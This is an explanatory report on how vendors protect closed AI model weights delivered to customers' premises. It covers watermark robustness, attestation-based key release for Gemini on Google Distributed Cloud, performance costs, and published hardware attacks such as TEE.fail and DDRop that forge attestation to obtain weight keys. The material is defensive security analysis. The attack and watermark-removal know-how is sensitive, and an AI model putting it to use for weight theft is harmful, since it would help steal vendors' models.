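The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists further fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning (deleting part of the network) and merging with another model as changes that can erase a fingerprint. People who downloaded miqu made several of these changes out of curiosity. One asked in the thread whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantising the model. Another answered that Mistral itself had handed out a quantised version. If so, the watermark had probably survived some compression already, though nobody outside Mistral could check.

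Fingerprints and watermarks have mostly survived quantisation in tests. *FPEdit* (2025), which inserts a fingerprint by editing a small part of the model, kept a near-perfect success rate after compression to 8 and to 4 bits per weight. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) could still detect its marks after quantising models from 16 bits. The same study also pruned 10% to 90% of the model's neurons in steps of 20 percentage points. Beyond 30%, the model's accuracy fell so far that a thief would have little use for it, so losing the mark hardly mattered.

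Fine-tuning damages question-and-answer marks more. *Prompt2Fingerprint* retrained its marked models on general instructions and on medical conversations, and most kept their fingerprints almost perfectly. *EverTracer* (2025) compared several methods after further fine-tuning and found some success rates of 0%, which leave the vendor unable to verify anything.

Merging a marked model with another dilutes the mark. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) set up tests with nine mixtures, in which the marked model's share ranged from 90% to 10%. In the simplified scheme above, averaging at a 10% share would shrink the mark from 10 to 1, too little to stand out from the random total of about 2. The thief would also keep only a tenth of whatever distinguished the stolen model from the other one. *FPEdit* reports that a rival method resists merging well, but that method makes the model worse and relies on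 garbled text that is easy to detect.

Most of these tests imitate ordinary use by someone who isn't looking for a mark. A determined thief may be able to remove it. The survey describes MEraser, a fine-tuning method that removes implanted triggers while keeping the model useful. Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy. It cannot show whether an employee leaked it, a hacker took it or management approved, so the contract has to make the customer liable in each case.

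### RAND's security levels and the number of copies

RAND defines the five levels of its security scale by the attackers each should stop. The highest is for top-priority operations by the most capable states. The other four are:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption, access logs |
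| 2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic attempts | Storage only on servers, keys in a management system, tracking of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |

By RAND's standards, an employee who uploads a file to Hugging Face is a level 3 threat, and Mistral's customer would have needed to meet that level, including everything required at levels 1 and 2, to stop the leak. A large bank might manage that, but a small hospital probably would not. A vendor's excellent security at its own offices does little to protect weights that a customer keeps on a poorly protected server.

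RAND also advises developers to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. On-premises delivery works against that advice because each new customer adds at least one more site. Suppose every site held the same model and had an independent 1% chance of leaking it each year. The chance of the model leaking within a year would be 18% for a vendor with 20 sites and 63% for a vendor with 100.

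In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme to the techniques used to build models. Their new levels supplement the 2024 ones, which they call weight security levels. They consider weights easier to protect than techniques because a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, an advantage that an on-premises vendor partly gives up. They also note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a leak to a competitor can harm the vendor beyond the loss of one model.

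Encryption under a key that the customer's staff never hold would have left Mistral's leaker with an unreadable file.

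## Running the whole model in encrypted hardware: Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) puts Google's cloud software on servers in a customer's own building, and since 2025 customers have been able to run Gemini, a closed-weight model, on them. GDC runs the model inside a TEE and keeps the key from the customer's staff, so administrators can use the model and switch it off but are not supposed to be able to read its weights.

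### What Google offers on site

*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of GDC. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware while Google manages the software over the internet. The air-gapped version is for fully disconnected sites and runs on hardware that Google supplies.

Google announced Gemini for GDC in April 2025. According to Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (2025), the air-gapped version was already authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels. On August 27, Google made Gemini generally available on air-gapped sites and offered connected customers a preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google listed models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and hardware including NVIDIA's Hopper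 and newer Blackwell GPUs.

For connected sites, Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* specify a single Dell server model with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 (Hopper) GPUs, and the software runs on no other configuration. The customer buys and maintains the server, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Supporting only one configuration probably makes attestation easier, because Google has to know in advance what a genuine machine looks like.

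Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported on October 30 that a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and servers with a newer chip, NVIDIA's Blackwell B300, were generally available in the air-gapped version. A search tool that lets staff question their own documents, audio and video was in preview. Connected customers had been able to preview newer Flash models on Blackwell since April.

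On-site customers get Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line of models, rather than its strongest model. In the same month, Google began offering Gemini 4 Argon on its cloud, according to Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*. A leak from a customer's building would therefore do Google less harm than a leak of its strongest model, though that may not be why Google chose Flash. GDC also runs open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and models from Mistral, so a customer can test on the same machine whether Gemini is worth the extra restrictions.

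Other companies resell the system. TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* describes an Indian version for defence and government, which the telecoms company Airtel manages with its own staff on site. Cirrascale, a specialist cloud company, sells Gemini as a disconnected appliance with eight GPUs, according to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Resellers' staff also have access to the machine, so Google has to protect the weights from them too.

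### Promises about prompts and promises about weights

Most of the publicity concerns the customer's data. In April 2025 NVIDIA promised that nobody would be able to view or modify customers' prompts or fine-tuning data, and added separately that model owners could protect against unauthorised access. Kumar's post on NVIDIA's blog, *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, mentions only the prompts and fine-tuning data. A year later the promise still concerned those two, with the addition that even the infrastructure's operators could not see them (IT-Online, *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI*, 2026). On site the operator is usually the customer, so this addition mainly keeps prompts from the customer's own administrators.

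Google benefits most from the protection for weights but says less about it. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* advertises training material on how to "protect model weights and prompt data in use". Dell, which makes the servers, says that the CPU and GPU protections together keep both models and data encrypted during use. These statements describe a technical aim and don't commit anyone to paying if it fails, so a customer that wants such a commitment has to negotiate it.

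Keeping prompts on site also depends on what the software sends out. The connected version needs a connection to Google for management, attestation, model downloads and what the installation page calls a "recitation check service". The name suggests a check on whether an answer repeats existing text, but the page does not specify what the service transmits. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* states that customers keep all their data on their premises, and a hospital would be wise to ask how the recitation check fits with that. This concern does not apply to an air-gapped site, which has no connection to Google.

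### From an encrypted file to a running model

Google Cloud's technical pages for the connected version cover attestation but not the handling of keys. NVIDIA has published a reference design that does cover it, and the outline is probably similar for Gemini:

1. The encrypted weights arrive at the site.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, and detects attempts to alter it.
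3. A program inside the virtual machine contacts the key broker, which replies with a challenge, a value that it will accept only once.
4. The CPU signs a report on the software it has loaded, and the GPU signs a report on its own state. The reports are tied to the challenge and to a new transport key, which belongs to this one launch.
5. The broker checks that the signatures come from genuine chips, that the software matches the approved version, that the manufacturers have not revoked the chips' certificates, and that the reports answer the challenge it has just sent.
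6. If everything matches, the broker seals the weight key, meaning that it encrypts it so that only this virtual machine can open it. The host passes the sealed key along without being able to read it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

Each check in step 5 blocks a specific attack. Without the challenge, a thief could record the reports from a genuine machine and replay them months later from a fake one. Without the revocation check, the broker would keep trusting a chip after someone had extracted its signing key. The transport key prevents a relay attack, in which a hostile host forwards a genuine machine's reports and obtains the weight key.

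The scheme also depends on who runs the broker. If the customer's administrators can change the broker's list of approved software, they can approve a program that writes the weights to disk. NVIDIA places the broker outside the virtual machine and leaves the choice of operator open. To stop a hostile customer, the vendor has to run the broker itself or put it in a separate TEE.

GPU confidential computing extends the protection from the CPU to the GPU. The CPU encrypts data before putting it in a memory buffer that the host can see, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange results over a fast direct connection called NVLink. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, point out that the H100, a Hopper chip, does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so protected traffic between H100s has to take a slow route through the CPU. NVIDIA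 says Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

The difference may affect Google's connected product, whose H200 GPUs belong to the same generation as the H100. Google Cloud doesn't explain on its pages how that server protects the traffic between its GPUs. An exposed link would do limited damage, because during normal use it mostly carries the layers' intermediate results. Those could reveal a lot about a prompt, but a thief would have to work backwards from them to get the weights.

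Sources disagree about the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues say the H100 does not encrypt it but Blackwell does, while Jain and colleagues warn about physical probes on NVIDIA's confidential chips in general.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, released an open standard for the key release, called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the problem WCM addresses, which is that the vendor has no technical means of enforcing its contract once the weights leave its data centre. Under WCM the vendor signs conditions for the receiving system, and the weights stay encrypted until the system proves it meets them. The vendor can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

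According to OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, "WCM protects the model from the customer." The broker's checks are the ones in step 5 above, so WCM adds little new cryptography. Its potential value is a common format for vendors and customers. If vendors adopt the standard, a hospital that runs models from three of them could use one kind of broker and one audit procedure for all three.

WCM was released as a developer preview. OPAQUE reported running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reported that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which matters because the broker recognises software by its fingerprint.

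The public test suite has 91 checks in four levels. All of them pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The quick-start demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary program, with a placeholder instead of a key. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the code follows its own rules. A vendor has to test a particular server to find out whether it would release the vendor's weights to an impostor.

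WCM does not solve the problem of stolen signing keys, which OPAQUE acknowledges by pointing to research on physical attacks.

### Taking access back

A vendor may want to withdraw a model because the customer has stopped paying or because a chip has turned out to be insecure. It can refuse the key the next time the server starts, or it can require a running server to check in regularly. Refusing the key may take a long time to have any effect. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so a server may not need to request the key again until someone restarts it.

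According to Google Cloud, the connected version needs a constant internet connection for a regular signal, called a heartbeat, that maintains the attestation. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it resumes. A hospital would therefore lose its on-site model during a long internet outage, even though the model, data and users are all in the same building.

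The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud needs no connection to Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A disconnected site has no heartbeat, or regular check-in with the vendor. The system that releases keys has to run inside the customer's building, where a message withdrawing permission cannot reach it. The site's list of revoked chips also goes out of date. If researchers extract a chip's signing key in March and the site gets its next update in June, the local broker will trust that chip for three months.

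Vendors could issue keys that expire, but the software would then need a reliable clock, and the customer usually controls the clock on an isolated network. A customer might keep an expired key working by setting the clock back, unless the protected hardware kept its own record of time that nobody could rewind. Alternatively, the vendor could send someone with a new key every few months, which gets expensive with many sites and is awkward at classified ones.

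The customer may also object to the vendor having this control. A defence ministry buys a disconnected system partly so that no foreign company can switch it off, and Airtel advertises independence from Google Cloud as a form of sovereignty. Stronger vendor control makes the system harder to sell to such buyers. In practice, a vendor may have to rely on withholding updates for leverage. A customer that breaks its contract can keep running the old model, but that model will gradually become less useful as newer ones come out.

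Withdrawal protects the vendor against a customer that keeps using the model after its licence expires, and limits the harm from a machine that has become untrustworthy but still holds its secrets. It cannot take back a copy that a thief has already decrypted.

### The cost in speed

Computing directly on encrypted numbers can take up to 10,000 times the normal running time, according to Chrapek and colleagues. TEEs usually slow computation by a few per cent, though some workloads lose a third of their speed.

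In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai ran each test with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection hardly slowed the arithmetic inside the GPU, and the delays came from communication.

One delay occurs whenever the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work. The instruction travels over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. That is trivial once, but common software issues many instructions for each step of an answer. In one test with the model Qwen3.5-9B and eight simultaneous requests, the software issued about 185 per step:

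185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Protection increased the time per step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and the difference of 2.28 milliseconds was very close to the prediction. Output fell by one third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Software that bundles many instructions into one avoids most of this slowdown, as does a larger batch, which spreads the fixed delay over more requests.

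A related problem affected the standard version of SGLang, which normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. With protection on, the GPU had to wait for the copy, which reduced speed by as much as 39% for Qwen3-8B on one GPU. After patches removed this wait, another model on one GPU ran within 1% of its unprotected speed in a test with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Customers who see a large slowdown with standard software may therefore have a problem that has already been fixed.

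The other delay comes from encrypting NVLink, and software can reduce it but not remove it. Encryption reduces the link's bandwidth by about 10% to 18%. Before a model answers, its GPUs process the whole prompt at once and exchange large amounts of data. They then generate the answer one token at a time and exchange little data. A longer answer spreads the delay from the first stage over more tokens. In a test on the 229-billion-weight model MiniMax-M2.7, the performance loss fell from 14.4% with answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% with answers of 2,048. In repeated runs, the loss for the longer answers was closer to 3%.

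So a hospital that uses the model to sort incoming letters, with a long prompt and a one-word answer each time, would probably lose the most speed, while one that drafts discharge summaries would barely notice. Splitting a model across more GPUs than it needs also increases the loss, because more data crosses the encrypted links. With four GPUs instead of eight, MiniMax lost only 1.5% to encryption and delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed.

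NVIDIA says that protected systems reach up to 98% of normal performance. It tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a B300 server with between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The average performance loss was 4.9% with 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% with 8,192-token prompts. The 98% figure is a best case, but even the worst result, a 7.5% loss, is acceptable to most customers.

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared GPUs with CPUs by running Meta's Llama 2 inside two kinds of Intel TEE and on a rented H100.

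| Measured by | Hardware | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor | Llama 2, various batch and prompt sizes | Usually under 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
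| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests | 34% to 39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The processors did well with small models. When requests came one at a time or in small batches, a protected GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a protected processor, but at a batch size of 128 the two cost the same. Intel supported the study and provided hardware, so a result in favour of its processors deserves some caution, but it makes sense that an expensive GPU is wasteful when it has little to do. A clinic with a small fine-tuned model might not need a GPU, in which case the model's weights would stay in memory that the processor encrypts.

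Gemini customers need GPUs, and the CPU results were worse for a large model. Llama 2 70B did not fit in the memory attached to one processor, and when the researchers spread the work over two, the loss rose to between 12% and 24% under one Intel technology and was as much as 230% under the other.

Startup is also slower, because the weights have to cross the encrypted PCIe connection. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer speed of 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. The 140 GB model from the earlier example would take 40 seconds to load instead of 3, which hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks. They did not measure how long attestation takes or how models spread over several servers perform. Protection blocks the shortcut that GPUs in different machines usually use to exchange data, which could become important as Dell adds support for multi-server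 clusters.

None of these groups tested Gemini, but the results for other large models on Blackwell are consistent enough to make a loss of a few per cent a sensible guess for a well-configured server, with a larger loss for short answers.

### Fine-tuning a model the customer cannot read

The customer can fine-tune the model without reading its weights, even though the training program has to read them. The customer sends its examples into the confidential virtual machine, where a training program that the vendor has approved decrypts them, trains the model and keeps the result inside. The customer sees some progress figures and can query the tuned model afterwards.

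The training program usually doesn't need to alter the original weights. In a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), it leaves the weights W of a layer as they are and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, alongside them. Where the layer used to compute XW, it now computes

XW + XAB

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The server can store these additions, called an adapter, in a small separate file.

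Both parties have an interest in the adapter because it may contain traces of the customer's records and is of little use without the vendor's weights. One sensible arrangement would be to encrypt it with a key that the customer controls and release that key only to the attested virtual machine. The vendor could then update its software without being able to read the adapter, and the customer could delete the adapter by destroying the key.

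The customer cannot use its own training program, because a program that can read the weights can also write them out, even a few digits at a time in a log file. The vendor therefore has to approve the training software and everything it outputs, and attestation ensures that the approved version is the one running. Hospital researchers who want to try an unusual method would have to ask the vendor to build it in.

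Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and if the customer's training examples stay secret, the vendor cannot see whether they come from medical records or teach the model to help with cyberattacks. The vendor could run an automatic test on the tuned model before allowing its use, but at a disconnected site it would never see the result.

Google has mostly steered customers away from fine-tuning and towards retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the customer's files and adds them to the prompt. When Shirodkar announced Gemini for GDC, he recommended this method and said it eliminated the need for fine-tuning, which is too strong a claim. Retrieval works well for supplying facts, such as a bank's current lending rules, but less well for teaching a skill, such as reading a particular kind of scan. It does leave the weights unchanged, and staff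 can correct a fact by editing a document. The interfaces that Google Cloud lists for the connected version let customers chat with a model and see which models are available, but the list doesn't mention training.

Google is developing TPU 8tx, a system that uses its own chips to offer confidential inference and fine-tuning to regulated industries. It announced the system in November 2026 (*What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in November*, 2026). It is unclear whether customers will be able to install the system in their own buildings.

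Training would lose more speed than answering questions, because it makes the GPUs exchange far more data. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 11% and 13% when training models of about 40 billion weights on eight B200s, and 24% with a more compact number format that normally saves time. They trained whole models, and training an adapter might lose less speed.

A fine-tuning service also gives a hostile customer more to attack, because it has to accept files, settings and data formats from that customer. NVIDIA's reference design does not protect against flaws in the application inside the virtual machine. If a bug let a maliciously crafted file copy weights into the output, attestation would still succeed, because it only confirms that the approved program is running.

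## Attacks by someone who can touch the machine: TEE.fail and DDRop

A TEE on a customer's premises has to protect the weights from the customer, who has physical access to the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* (2026) that Intel and AMD meant their server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide physical security, yet many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. For example, some blockchain networks let anyone join with a computer kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation.

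A vendor that sends closed weights to a customer is in much the same position as those networks. The customer controls access to the server room, the start-up firmware and the operating system, and can take the server apart without permission. Two groups of researchers have shown that a dishonest customer would need little equipment for an attack. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and the memory to observe or alter the traffic. The processor encrypts what it sends to memory, but the memory modules plug into ordinary sockets, so an attacker can insert such a board.

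### Why repeated ciphertext gives secrets away

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are the processor features behind confidential virtual machines. Both encrypt each block of memory using only a secret key and the block's address, so the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of the physical attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025.

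Suppose a program always stores a patient's test result, "positive" or "negative", at the same address. An eavesdropper who sees different ciphertexts for Monday's and Tuesday's patients knows that the results differ without decrypting either. If the eavesdropper then learns Monday's result some other way, they can read every later one. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) calls a list that matches ciphertexts to their contents a dictionary, and accepts that an attacker who watches the memory repeatedly can build one for each 16-byte block.

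A dictionary is practical only when a block has few possible values. A 16-byte block holds eight 2-byte weights and has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so nobody could list enough of them to read a model's weights this way. Cryptographic keys are more exposed because of how programs use them. To sign a message, a typical program picks a secret one-time number and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table at each step. With five bits per step, the table has 2⁵ = 32 entries and a 256-bit number needs 52 fetches. An eavesdropper who can match every fetch to a table entry learns the whole number. Anyone with that number and the signature can calculate the long-term signing key with simple arithmetic.

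Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and resisted this kind of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, it covered only 512 MB of memory, and Intel gave up the stronger protection to reach the 1 TB that servers need. To vary the encryption, a processor must count its writes to each block, which takes more storage and memory traffic as the memory grows.

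### TEE.fail: stolen attestation keys

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses these repetitions. Earlier work had put the cost of eavesdropping on server memory at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records electrical signals), tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

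The TEE.fail paper reports tests on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. The attack worked on DDR5 memory, which current servers use, whereas two other 2025 attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on the older DDR4. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 among the affected processors.

On the Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key that a server uses to certify its other attestation keys by observing a single signing operation. The machines had all of Intel's updates and still counted as fully trusted. With that key, the researchers could sign any TDX report on any computer, even one without a TEE.

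The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not recover AMD's attestation key. OpenSSL's code takes the same time whatever the key is, which protects the key from attackers who time the code, but not from those who watch the memory. AMD had also added a feature that hides the ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads it from the wires.

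In another test, the researchers bypassed attestation. They took a private key from a protected program on the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain a master key shared by all the network's validators (the computers that check transactions). A vendor that encrypted its weights with the same key for every customer would create a similar weakness, because a thief would need to extract the key at only one site.

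### How GPU work passed NVIDIA's check

The GPU signs its own attestation report with a key derived from a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture. Chuang and colleagues got around this without the secret by taking a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer and presenting it as their own, supported by forged CPU credentials. They then ran two applications, an LLM chat interface and a service for hosting programmers' notebooks, without any TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's check.

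This worked because the GPU's report proves only that a genuine, correctly configured GPU exists. The software in the confidential virtual machine has to establish that this GPU is the one doing the work, and the CPU's report is the evidence that this software is the approved version. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study of NVIDIA's protections by IBM and Ohio State University, reaches a similar conclusion from the design. The virtual machine handles all sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too.

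A vendor's key broker could therefore verify the signatures on the CPU and GPU reports and still send the weight key to an ordinary server.

### DDRop: writes that never arrive

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, while DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, changes what the processor reads back from memory. A processor with TDX or SEV-SNP can confirm that a block of memory is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, call this missing guarantee freshness. They compare the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents the owner from adding a new line, the next reader finds the old line, which still makes sense.

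The DDRop interposer causes selected writes to fail and suppresses the error signal that would alert the processor. The old ciphertext stays in memory and decrypts normally when the processor reads it back. Parts for a batch of ten cost $159 per device, excluding labour and development. The interposer takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down. The DDRop team published the circuit diagrams and firmware.

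On TDX, DDRop targets the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Trusted firmware manages these tables and fills each new one with blank entries. When DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there earlier, and the processor treats it as valid permissions. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. The researchers used this access in two ways.

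In one, the researchers switched another virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. The attack overwrites the victim's settings with data that decrypts to random noise, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. They then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original settings, without changing the victim's attestation status. An on-premises customer could use this against a running model to look for the weight key, or for the weights themselves on their way to the GPU.

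In the other attack, they started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its launch measurement (a fingerprint of the software it started with) with that of a legitimate program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false fingerprint, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a signing key.

The researchers could turn on debugging and read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode, called logical integrity, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The forged fingerprint also works in the stronger, optional mode. That mode makes it harder to read a virtual machine, which is a cloud customer's main worry, but it does not help with a threat that an on-premises model vendor also faces, an attacker using a fake virtual machine to request the weights.

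AMD's SEV-SNP also doesn't check that data read from memory is the latest version, so an attacker can make a protected virtual machine continue with old data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited, and the researchers forged reports only on Intel machines.

### Attacks that need no interposer

A customer may not have to open the server to attack it. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD processors contain a separate security processor that sets up a table controlling access to each page of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The server's start-up firmware configures the internal network that carries the security processor's writes. With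 malicious firmware, the researchers diverted those writes, and the table stayed uninitialised even though the system reported success.

Like DDRop, Fabricked causes writes to memory to be lost, but inside the processor instead of on the way to the memory module. The attack worked every time and let the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers confirmed it on Zen 5 processors, and AMD has issued firmware updates that also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4. AMD set out to fix Fabricked, unlike the interposer attacks, because its threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted.

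XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a later attack on the same internal network. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass while important protections remain uninitialised. The attacker can then read and modify memory and forge reports. The attack requires control of the start-up firmware and of the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines (Khandelwal, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*), and a customer running its own server controls both.

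*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method of extracting a built-in secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan server chips. Each chip calculates its signing keys from its secret and the firmware version, so a thief who has the secret can forge reports showing the newest firmware version. No update can replace the secret, so AMD would have to stop trusting that chip.

Relaying a report is simpler than forging one. A hostile server receives the broker's challenge, forwards it to a genuine TEE somewhere else, and passes the answer back. The answer is authentic and recent, so it passes the signature and challenge checks. This works when the software that sets up an encrypted connection treats attestation as a separate step, because the report then doesn't show that the genuine TEE is at the other end of the connection.

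The transport key in NVIDIA's key-release design prevents this as long as it stays secret. A customer who extracts it from the genuine machine's memory can run the other end of the connection on any computer. TEE.fail's borrowed GPU report was also a kind of relay, because the check did not tie the GPU to the computer that presented its report.

### Why one forged report is enough

The broker sends the weight key after a successful check. If the report was false, the program that receives the key can decrypt the weights on the customer's machine and write them to an ordinary disk, which takes about a minute for a 140 GB model on a fast drive. The customer can then remove the interposer, restart the genuine software and pass every later check with true reports.

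The vendor can't recover the file once it is stolen. If Intel or AMD revokes a stolen signing key, the broker will refuse the next forged report, but the thief already has the file. A vendor that suspected a theft would have to rely on watermarks and legal action.

Stolen customer data is a more limited loss than stolen weights. A dishonest cloud operator who breaks into a TEE gets the prompts that pass through it during the attack, and the losses stop when the customer leaves. Every on-premises site holds the complete weights from the first day, identical apart from any watermark, so one successful attack yields as much as a year of access.

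An ordinary hospital probably still wouldn't try this. Someone would have to understand the published attacks well enough to adapt them to a particular server, and a company caught with an interposer in its machine would have trouble claiming it was an accident. But the hardware is cheap, and skilled help costs very little compared with training a leading model. A customer acting for a hostile state would have the skills and little fear of a lawsuit.

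### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that such attacks are outside what their products protect against. Intel said the research did not change its position, and AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". According to SC Media, both companies responded the same way to DDRop.

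These positions are consistent, and Intel had published the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021. But the positions are a poor fit for on-premises use, because a vendor whose weights leak through an interposer cannot blame the chipmaker, which never promised to prevent that.

Intel's technical paper sets out what TDX protects in each mode:

| Attack on memory | Default mode (logical integrity) | Cryptographic integrity mode |
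|---|---|---|
| Software reads it | Protected | Protected |
| Software alters it | Protected | Protected |
| Software replays old data | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads it | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker alters it | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker replays old data | Not protected | Not protected |

"Partly protected" against reading means the encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, but not against someone who watches the data change.

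In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor stores a 28-bit tag with every 64-byte block of memory. It calculates the tag from the block's ciphertext and address using a secret key, then recalculates and compares it when it reads the block. An attacker who alters the ciphertext and guesses the tag has about one chance in 268 million of being right. But this mode doesn't stop DDRop from dropping writes, because the old block and its old tag both stay in place and still match. The tags also take up space normally used to correct memory errors, which makes the server somewhat less reliable.

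The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. Intel suggests it as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which made two addresses lead to the same memory. An on-premises vendor should probably insist on it because it stops DDRop from getting into a running model's memory, but it doesn't prevent the forged fingerprint or TEE.fail's eavesdropping.

NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) goes further than the CPU makers by listing protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, with interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory as examples. For the computer's main memory, however, it relies on the CPU makers' protection. The CPU makers exclude interposers, so nobody has promised the vendor that main memory is safe from this attack. The threat model for NVIDIA's on-premises reference design,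 a separate document, excludes physical attacks altogether.

NVIDIA protects its PCIe link much better than the CPU makers protect memory. The encryption changes a starting value with every message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. Both ends also count the messages, so the receiver rejects an old one. This is easier on a link than in memory because messages arrive in order and one counter covers them all. A program can read any block of memory at any time, so each block would need its own counter.

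### Weights inside the GPU

According to Gu and colleagues, a firewall in the chip blocks the host from reading the unencrypted weights in the GPU's memory. Nertney (2023) writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the GPU keeps its memory locked during a reset until it has erased the contents, so a thief cannot restart the chip and read what is left.

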